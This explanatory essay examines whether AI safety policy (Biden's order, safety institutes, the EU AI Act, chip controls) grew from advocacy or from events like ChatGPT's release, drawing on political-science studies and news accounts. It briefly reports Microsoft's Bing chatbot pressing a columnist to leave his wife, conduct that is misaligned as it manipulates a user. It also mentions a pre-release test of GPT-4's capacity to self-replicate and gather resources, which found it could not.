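# Did AI safety policy come from advocates or from events such as the release of ChatGPT?

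## How to ask what would have happened anyway

AI safety policy is the body of laws, executive orders and public institutions through which governments try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Very little of it existed when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Four later measures stand out. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the US government. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), the EU's legal term for AI that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. In 2025 California and New York enacted laws on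 frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

Explanations of these measures draw on events, advocacy and the statements of AI companies. A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda, and the release of ChatGPT is the usual example. Advocacy means organised work by groups outside government to bring about AI safety rules, including the think tanks and government staff placements that safety funders pay for. It doesn't include lobbying by AI companies or public warnings by their chief executives. The warnings count as a separate cause.

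Claiming that advocacy mattered means comparing what happened with a counterfactual baseline, which is the policy that would probably have existed without organised safety advocacy if all else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that baseline, and people who work on AI safety have disputed since November 2023 how much regulation it would have included.

### Whether, when, what and for how long

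"Would it have happened anyway?" combines four questions: whether any measure would have come at all, when, with what content, and how long it would have lasted. The answers can differ for a single law, as with the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress. A deadlock implies that legislators were already fighting over oil-spill legislation, so some law might have passed in a later year without the accident. The spill clearly affected the timing. Its effect on the content is much less clear, because a wrecked tanker shows that prevention failed but not which rules should replace the old ones. How long the act would last depended largely on its being a statute, which only Congress could repeal.

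The political scientist Thomas Birkland describes another disaster programme, Project Impact, in *Lessons of Disaster*. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set it up in 1997 to help communities reduce damage before disasters struck. When an earthquake shook the Seattle area in 2001, supporters credited the programme with the relatively small amount of damage there. The Bush administration ended it that year anyway, calling it ineffective, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million in funding. Birkland attributes this to the programme's having been the initiative of FEMA's director, with no mandate from Congress and few local champions to fight for it. Biden's AI order also had no mandate from Congress, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Advocates might therefore have little influence on whether a president signs an order but a great deal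 on whether any of it outlasts that presidency, or the reverse.

### Policy windows

The standard account of how attention turns into policy comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon built on an older theory of organisations, the "garbage can" model. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises that model as one in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon grouped these elements into three streams.

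*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) describes the three streams. In the problem stream, statistics, feedback on existing programmes or a focusing event lead people to see a condition as a problem that demands action. In the policy stream, specialists who are rarely in public view work on proposals and discard those that are unworkable, too expensive or at odds with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the activity of interest groups and the make-up of the government. Policy entrepreneurs, people who work to get a favoured proposal adopted, try to join the streams.

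Advocates can succeed only during a policy window, a short period when attention, political will and a ready proposal coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call this an often fleeting opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts abruptly to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so proposals may have to exist before the attention arrives. They add that many windows open but most close before anyone uses them.

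On this account, events and advocates each make the other more effective. Without a ready proposal, an event produces hearings and speeches until news coverage fades. A proposal can sit in a think tank's files for years if no event draws attention to it. Events should also influence when a law passes, while advocates influence its text. Schiff's own study shows a case where one stream was weak. It covers 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. General statements about ethics were common in these documents but often failed to become specific policy solutions, and most of the events and statistics cited concerned economics or geopolitics.

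One weakness of Kingdon's framework for assigning causes is that analysts usually identify a policy window after a government has adopted a measure, when they can nearly always find some attention, some proposal and some political will. The framework helps analysts decide where to look for evidence, but it gives no estimate of how often events or campaigns lead to policy.

### How often events change policy

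Kingdon also used the term "focusing event" loosely, and Birkland defined it more precisely. In Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups often then try to expand the issue or contain it.

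ChatGPT's release only partly fits the definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it at about the same time. But it caused no disaster, and the dangers people saw in it were not tied to a particular place or group of victims. DeLeo and colleagues had similar trouble classifying COVID-19. The pandemic profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press, but they concluded that it was not a focusing event in the classic sense because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts. They also cite research finding that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. A series of increasingly capable models may be closer to that slower process than to an oil spill. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) does treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing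 event, but the effect it examines is a further concentration of power in large technology companies.

An event can put an issue on the agenda without determining what becomes law. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in US state legislatures by 15% but had no significant effect on the enactment of laws that tighten gun restrictions. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the annual number of laws that loosen restrictions doubled in the following year, so the effect on legislation depended on which party was in power.

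In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) used data from 85 countries to test whether disasters lead to reform. They compared the scores governments gave their own disaster policies in 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of floods, storms and other hazards in each country. Some 63 countries reported improvement, but the improvement had no general relation to how often or how hard disasters had struck. Where the averages differed, the harder-hit countries tended to have improved less. These findings call for some caution because governments graded themselves, and a global average leaves room for exceptions such as Chile, which had unusually large economic losses and a large change in policy. Still, most governments reported progress whether or not they had been hit hard, so someone studying a single country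 who saw a flood and then a reform would often have credited the flood with a change that was already under way.

### How often lobbying changes policy

The best general evidence on organised advocacy comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008). The five political scientists asked Washington lobbyists to name the issue they had worked on most recently. This gave them a random sample of 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, many of them obscure, whereas studies of lobbying tend to focus on well-known disputes. They then followed each issue for about four years.

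| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

So defenders of existing policy usually win, but when policy does change, the change is more often large than small. Change also takes time. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the first two-year period and continued after it.

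A side's total resources had almost no correlation with its success after four years (0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Allies in government mattered more. In a lecture on the same data, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, Baumgartner (2008) reported that the side with the larger lobbying budget won on 52% of the issues where a comparison was possible, and the side with more high-level government allies won on 78%. The president's position mattered most. With other factors at typical values, defenders of an existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was.

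Public attention was a weak predictor too, with a correlation of 0.11 between an issue's prominence and change after four years. Significant change came on four of the seven most prominent issues, but three of those four were major presidential initiatives, and Baumgartner and colleagues suspect that the president's involvement drew the attention.

None of these figures measures what advocacy adds. Every issue in the sample had at least one lobbyist working on it, so the study offers no comparison with issues that had none. Wealthy coalitions also tend to provoke wealthy opponents, and when two strong campaigns cancel each other out, a correlation shows no effect from either. It is also unclear how far the results apply to AI. Baumgartner argues that most lobbying is about revising existing policies that already reflect the balance of power. In 2022 there was hardly any existing policy on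 frontier models to revise, so the 58 failures in 98 are at best a loose guide. The finding about allies probably applies better. About 40% of the advocates in the study were government officials, which is one reason to count staff placements as advocacy when safety funders pay for them.

### Two tests for a causal claim

Political scientists use process tracing to test a causal claim about a single case, such as one executive order, because averages cannot settle what happened in it. They check for the evidence that the claim predicts, including drafts, dates and meetings.

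Suppose a think tank claims that it gave officials the compute threshold in a new rule, meaning the amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations, above which legal duties apply. For the claim to be true, the think tank's proposal must be older than the first official draft that contains the threshold. This is a hoop test. Failing it rules the claim out, but passing it does not confirm the claim, because several other groups may have published the same idea earlier. An archived email in which an official pastes the think tank's paragraph into the draft would be a smoking gun. In the scheme that Bennett (2014) sets out in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, passing a smoking-gun test is enough to sustain the claim, although it does not exclude other explanations. Officials do not keep every email, so failing to find one does limited damage to the claim. According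 to BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, a missing smoking gun weakens an explanation without eliminating it.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. The think tank's claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. The dates would fit 95% of the time if the claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false. Dates that fit raise the claim's probability to 66%, while dates that don't fit lower it to 9%. Investigators would find the email 20% of the time if the claim is true and 1% of the time if it is false. Starting again from 50%, finding the email raises the probability to 95%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 45%.

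Real evidence is seldom this conclusive. Mahoney, who has written on the logic of these tests, warns that when the evidence leaves considerable doubt, both tests become "straw in the wind" tests, which can somewhat strengthen or weaken a claim but can't settle it. A smoking gun also supports only the specific claim it fits. The email would show where the threshold came from, but officials might have written a similar rule without it, taking the number from another source. The release of ChatGPT could also explain the rule's timing even if a think tank supplied its text.

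### Dividing the credit

When causes work together, even perfect knowledge would not give us a single figure for each cause's share of the effect. The following example uses invented chances that a government adopts some rule within a given period.

| | No advocacy | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| **No event** | 5% | 10% |
| **Event** | 30% | 70% |

Together, the event and the advocacy raise the chance from 5% to 70%, a gain of 65 points. Without the event, the chance falls from 70% to 10%, a loss of 60 points. Without the advocacy, it falls from 70% to 30%, a loss of 40 points. The two losses add up to 100 points, more than the 65-point gain, because each cause makes the other more effective. The part of the gain that needs both causes appears in both losses.

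The Shapley value, a rule from the mathematics of cooperative games, removes the double counting. It adds the causes one at a time, records what each contributes on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

- Event: 25 points if it comes first (from 5% to 30%) and 60 if it comes second (from 10% to 70%), an average of 42.5.
- Advocacy: 5 points if it comes first (from 5% to 10%) and 40 if it comes second (from 30% to 70%), an average of 22.5.

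These do add up to 65. By this rule, advocacy gets 35% of the credit. Dividing the loss from removing advocacy by the total gain gives it 62%, and counting only what advocacy achieves by itself gives it 8%. All three percentages come from the same four numbers, so a share of credit means little unless its author states the rule used to divide it. The counterfactual baseline is for a narrower question, which has a single answer. If the event still happens but the advocacy doesn't, the chance is 30% instead of 70%.

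The removal test can also give causes too little credit. If, in the same example, either cause alone raised the chance to 70% and both together raised it no higher, removing one would not lower the chance. The outcome would be overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The removal test would then give each cause zero, even though the two together account for the whole gain, while the Shapley value would give each 32.5 points. Adding company statements as a third cause makes the estimate harder, because three causes can be present or absent in eight combinations. We can observe only the one that happened, so the chances for the other seven are matters of judgement.

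### Causes that produce one another

Asking what would have happened without one cause assumes that the other causes would have stayed the same. In AI policy, however, advocacy and events affect each other. Advocacy organisations wrote and released the two open letters that made worldwide news in spring 2023, one calling for a pause in AI development and the other warning of extinction. Without the advocates, some of the public alarm would have been missing too. The heads of leading AI companies signed the second letter, so it was an event, a piece of advocacy and a company statement at once. Events also influence advocates. Birkland found that focusing events can lead interest groups to mobilise, and ChatGPT led to some of the advocacy of 2023 in this way.

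Companies are the hardest to place. Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology firms act within and across all of Kingdon's streams, mainly in their own interest. Their later paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), treats such firms as a distinct type of policy entrepreneur. But some of the people who run AI companies took their ideas about AI's dangers from the safety movement. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI, in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. When Altman told US senators in 2023 that governments should regulate powerful models, he was speaking for a company, but his position also drew partly on earlier advocacy.

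How much credit advocacy gets then depends on how much of it we imagine away. If only the campaigns of 2023 had not happened, company leaders would still have held the views they had formed by then and would still have voiced them. Those leaders might have said something else, or founded different companies, without the twenty years of writing, conferences and grants. Advocacy therefore gets less credit when we change only the 2023 campaigns than when we compare with a world that never had a safety movement, because the first comparison treats the leaders' statements as something that would have happened anyway.

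## What governments were doing about AI before ChatGPT, 2016 to November 2022

By November 2022, governments had been writing AI policy for about six years. They had published strategies, paid for research and endorsed voluntary principles, and several US states had regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring. But neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union required developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. Any estimate of what governments would have done without ChatGPT has to start from this trend.

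### Ethics in federal strategy documents

The 63 federal documents that Schiff studied give a fairly full picture of American priorities on AI up to 2020. They came from the government's AI website and ran to about 2,300 pages. Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the policy problems and solutions they discussed (16 of each) and by whether they presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or geopolitics.

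| Way of presenting AI | Documents that use it | Documents in which it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Mentions of ethics often appeared in introductions and mission statements. The problem mentioned most often was how to realise AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment (making AI systems act on human values) together made up only about 16% of the problems mentioned. Four kinds of solution made up 53% of the total: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training workers.

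Only 10 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, while 40 mentioned events such as technical advances or moves by rival countries. The documents hardly mention the concerns about AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had raised in widely reported statements. Warnings from famous people were evidently not enough to put AI risk into federal strategy. This evidence is limited because Schiff did all the labelling alone, and executive agencies may avoid citing scandals that their officials have in mind.

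Schiff suggests that ethical aims stalled partly because officials lacked practical ways to pursue them. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, wrote that it was unclear how AI standards should incorporate ethical considerations. But many documents called for risk assessments, reporting and best practices. Advocates who later wanted rules for frontier models could therefore propose tools officials already knew.

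### Did the public lead Congress?

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether public attention to AI influenced legislators. It used weekly counts from 2017 to 2019 of 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. When public posting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about AI 22% more than usual that week, or about 1.5 extra posts. A one-standard-deviation rise in congressional posting coincided with only 2% more posts from the public.

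The contrast between 22% and 2% is weaker evidence than it seems. Both figures describe what happened within the same week, and Congress's small weekly counts naturally swing by larger percentages than the public's tens of thousands of posts. Schiff's second model is more informative because it tests whether one group's posts predict the other's over the following two weeks. Public posting again predicted congressional posting, but not the reverse, and explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention.

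The effect held for AI in general and for AI as an economic issue, but Schiff found no statistically significant effect of public posts on congressional attention to ethics or to competition with other countries. Yet over the same three years, the share of Congress's AI posts about ethics grew from almost zero to about half, and the share about competition grew from almost zero to about a quarter. Something else must have driven that growth, and Schiff suggests that legislators may have relied on experts for geopolitical and military questions. People who post under #AI are a poor sample of the public, since many are probably enthusiasts or work in the industry.

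### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a late-2021 experiment on how well advocates could win legislators' attention when no crisis was under way. The researchers registered their study design in advance and worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. The message contained a story, expert information or, for comparison, only background on the think tank, and it presented AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar that December.

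Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the background-only message, and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff judged the two equally effective, and messages about ethics did as well as those about competition. A later article by Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that offices responded more in well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet passed an AI law.

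These increases are relative, so if 3 offices in 100 had responded to the background message, a 34% increase would bring that to about 4. A follow-up survey by the same researchers drew replies from only 129 of 7,355 legislators, or about 2%. Clicking a link also doesn't commit a legislator to anything. The political scientist Adam Zelizer described a more demanding test to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Zelizer briefed legislators in one Southern state on real bills and won roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefed. Advocates could therefore reach a few legislators with modest effort even in a quiet period. That may be enough to get a bill introduced, which takes only one sponsor, but passing it takes a majority.

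### State laws on uses of AI

State legislatures were already considering many AI bills. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) counts more than 150 between 2019 and 2022. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found 181 from 2018 to August 2022, of which 27 became law. Colorado barred insurers from using algorithms that discriminate by race or sex, and Illinois restricted the use of racial traits in automated hiring and credit decisions. Delaware told its agencies to plan for job losses, and Utah set up a partnership between universities and companies to develop AI. These laws dealt with particular uses of AI or its economic effects, and none set safety duties for developers of the most capable models.

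Advocacy played a part in these state laws, though it was mostly not about AI safety. In *Making AI policy* (2025), a Niskanen Center podcast episode, Parinandi credits consumer groups with promoting the consumer protection laws and large technology companies with promoting the economic development laws. Parinandi found no sign that states were copying their neighbours.

US states became more likely to adopt AI laws with each passing year and less likely when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues think legislators feared blame for promoting a technology that voters associate with job losses. The inflation result is doubtful because the study uses one national rate per year, so the effect of inflation is hard to separate from anything else that changed from year to year. Democratic control of a state's government was associated with more adoption, but the evidence for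 this was weak.

Early AI bills often had support from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues say this was because the issue was so new that neither party had a settled position on it, and because sponsors relied on academics and kept AI out of existing partisan disputes. The agreement was fading before ChatGPT. Votes on AI bills split along party lines more than the average vote did by 2022, according to Parinandi and colleagues.

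### The Blueprint, the NIST framework and Britain's strategy

On 4 October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It lists five principles for automated systems: safety and effectiveness, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Its examples come mainly from areas such as hiring, lending, housing, policing and health care. The Blueprint recommends that developers test systems before deployment, but it is not binding and does not specifically address frontier models.

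NIST was meanwhile preparing its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Congress had ordered the work in a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021, and NIST released drafts in March and August 2022. Although NIST published the final version in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT could not have prompted the project.

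Britain came closer to the AI safety movement's concerns. Its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 was mostly about investment, skills and adoption, but in it the government also said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that surpasses humans across all intellectual fields, and "non-aligned" means its goals conflict with human ones. That vocabulary comes from writing on AI safety, so advocates' ideas had reached British officials more than a year before ChatGPT. But they had little effect on regulation. In July 2022 the government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, with no new law at first.

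### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for training AI models and of equipment for making such chips. Officials chose this policy before there was general alarm about AI. The department had sent notices to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in late August, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the rule, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified the controls by citing the chips' military applications.

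Four of the officials who worked on the policy had previously been at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny was its founding director in 2019, when it started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI and that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Matheny, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan all went on to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, describes what they had proposed beforehand:

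- In February 2020, Chhabra and coauthors recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate the terms on which they exported leading AI chips to China.
- In April 2020, Khan and a coauthor argued for controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would still need to buy advanced chips from democracies.
- In August 2020, Buchanan identified computing power as a key input to AI and warned that the United States was running out of time to limit China's access to it.

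Khan returned to the case for keeping China dependent on imported chips in a policy brief of January 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*.

CSET's proposals are older than the rule, so the claim that CSET supplied the idea passes the hoop test. The rule matches the proposals most closely on chipmaking equipment. On chips, the government went further than Khan's argument about dependence by blocking sales of the best ones to China. WIRED reports that some officials decided in 2021 that keeping China dependent was no longer enough. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, had also recommended equipment controls, but Matheny was one of its members, so it was not a fully independent source.

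### What the appointment records show

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act to describe Buchanan's appointment. Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, then left to run RAND, a research organisation that later had a part in Biden's AI order. While at the White House, Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the federal government borrow staff from universities and other bodies. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

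Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding, according to the Washington Examiner. Buchanan developed these ideas at CSET, but taxpayers paid his White House salary, unlike in placements where the funder pays for the official's time in government.

The newspaper also describes a possible conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz had complained that AI fellows hired in this way might be serving their organisations' funders. CSET published its first proposals on chips in 2020, before Anthropic existed, which is evidence against the idea that it devised the policy for Anthropic's benefit. The Washington Examiner says that ties to CSET do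 not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views.

Buchanan replied that the aim had always been to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and he pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### Would rivalry with China have been enough?

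There is good evidence that some controls would have come without CSET. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the tightening of chip controls to 2018. The first Trump administration cut the Chinese technology company Huawei off from US suppliers in 2019, extended the ban in 2020 to foreign-made chips that relied on US technology, and worked with the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra also traces the policy to Trump's actions against Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. Both parties in Congress welcomed the 2022 controls, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

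The 2022 rule was still a large change. Trump's main measures had targeted named companies or especially advanced machines, whereas the new rule denied all of China the chips best suited to training AI. For years the United States had tried to stay one or two generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department favoured narrower restrictions than the White House did, and several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to getting the policy through. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* point out that few people outside the AI labs then accepted that more computing power would keep making models better. Without officials who believed this, an administration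 would have had less reason to act in 2022.

Rivalry with China would therefore probably have produced further chip restrictions at some point in the 2020s, but the CSET group probably brought them forward and aimed them at AI. Without that group, broad controls on AI chips might have waited until 2023 or 2024, when the success of ChatGPT made the chips' importance obvious. The advocates in this case had become officials, which fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that allies in government matter more than money.

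It is less clear that safety concerns drove the controls. Some former officials told WIRED that they were explicitly thinking about AGI. Others worried about AI-assisted hacking, propaganda or biological weapons, and some were thinking of a supercomputer that China had reportedly used to develop hypersonic missiles. The fear that China might build AGI first is also different from the fear that nobody could control it. The controls are good evidence that a think tank paid for by a safety funder could influence national policy without public pressure. They are weaker evidence that it could have won safety rules for American companies, because rivalry with China would have given those rules less support.

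The controls have lasted longer than Biden's AI order, although Trump has loosened them. Biden's officials tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. The Washington Examiner writes that Trump rescinded a rule restricting chip exports, apparently the later AI Diffusion Rule, which ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) describes as restricting AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies. Most of Biden's other chip controls were still in place in August 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue. The administration later decided to allow sales of the H200 too. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that those chips help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term.

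### The trend projected to December 2024

*Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), a dissertation from June 2022, concluded that US AI policy was still mainly the work of experts and that concern about ethics remained "partially superficial". The projection below extends this pre-ChatGPT trend from November 2022 to December 2024, assuming that public attention and safety advocacy both stay at their 2022 levels. The likelihoods are estimates based on judgement.

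| Area | November 2022 | December 2024, without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance | Blueprint published, NIST framework in draft | Both in use and still voluntary; perhaps an even chance of an executive order on agencies' own use of AI |
| US duties on frontier developers | None | None, with perhaps a 5–10% chance of a reporting rule |
| US state AI laws | 27 enacted since 2018 | About 14 to 27 more, mostly on particular uses of AI |
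| Chip controls on China | In force for a month | Still in force and probably tighter |
| Britain | Existing regulators responsible for AI | The same, with some official study of long-term risk but no safety institute |

The range for state laws is based on the 27 laws that states enacted between January 2018 and August 2022, nearly six a year. At that pace, states would have enacted about 14 more by the end of 2024, and at twice that pace, about 27 more. The EU would probably have passed its AI Act anyway, since the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. Chip controls would probably have tightened because Nvidia soon designed a new chip for China that stayed just within the 2022 limits.

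The estimate for duties on frontier developers is low because no such duties were proposed in the Blueprint, the NIST drafts or the state laws described here. Advocates might have won a reporting rule through allies in the White House, as the CSET group did with chips, but American AI companies would have had more reason to resist it. The assumption about public attention is the weakest part of the projection. Other companies were developing similar chatbots in 2022, so even without ChatGPT, one of them might have caused a comparable shock within a year or so.

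## The shock: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters, November 2022 to summer 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By June 2023, several political leaders were speaking publicly about AI as a possible threat to human survival. Seven events between those dates drew most of the attention.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Capability event |
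| 16 February 2023 | *The New York Times* publishes a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Capability event |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model | Mixture of capability event and company statement |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a pause in AI development | Advocacy product |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton explains his departure from Google | Mixture: one scientist's warning, prompted by new capabilities |
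| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee | Company statement |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction | Mixture of advocacy product and company statement |

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

ChatGPT made an existing kind of model free for anyone to use on a web page. It had more than a million users within days, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that it drew far more discussion than OpenAI's earlier image generator, DALL·E, because text matters in more jobs than images do, people find it harder to tell AI text from human work, and Microsoft soon built the technology into widely used products. They also describe the launch as a carefully staged media event, so OpenAI's publicity contributed to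 the shock along with the technology.

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. During a long conversation with the columnist Kevin Roose, which no advocacy group had arranged, the chatbot produced declarations of love and messages urging him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, treated this as a bug that a company would normally fix with an apology to the customer, except that Roose's article became one of the most-read in his newspaper's history. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, a critical chronology, describes a competition for alarming headlines that grew from there.

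When OpenAI released GPT-4, it also published a report on the model's safety tests. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by a safety researcher, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found that it could not do so effectively. OpenAI therefore drew attention to the safety movement's concerns as it released the product.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, dated its open letter eight days after GPT-4's release. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes the letter's central demand, that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They also asked for a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of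 computing power, outside audits and rules on liability. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed, but no leading lab paused. The advocates used GPT-4 as their benchmark, so they relied on a company's release as the occasion for their demands.

Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In an interview two days later, quoted in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), he said that humans might well turn out to be only a temporary stage in the development of intelligence. He had not signed the pause letter, and his warning probably owed more to the new models than to any campaign.

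At the Senate hearing, Altman proposed a government agency to license the most capable models. Asked about the pause letter, he said its framing was wrong and that audits and safety standards mattered more. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, so even after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter, an interested senator could take a warning about human survival as one about unemployment.

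Two weeks later, a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made that misreading harder. As Heaven describes it in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, the statement put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Hinton, Bengio, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Two politicians also signed, the California congressman Ted Lieu and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid.

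Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, telling *The New York Times* that many people already expressed such concerns in private. If so, the advocates' contribution was to get them to speak publicly and together. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype" and distracted regulators from those harms.

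### How far attention rose

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, though the true increase could be smaller because the articles were found through Google, which may favour recent pages. Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" also surged immediately after the launch. The paper describes this rise as several orders of magnitude, but Google reports search interest only on a relative scale from 0 to 100, and nobody was searching for "ChatGPT" before it existed. The article data end in May 2023 and the search data in October 2023.

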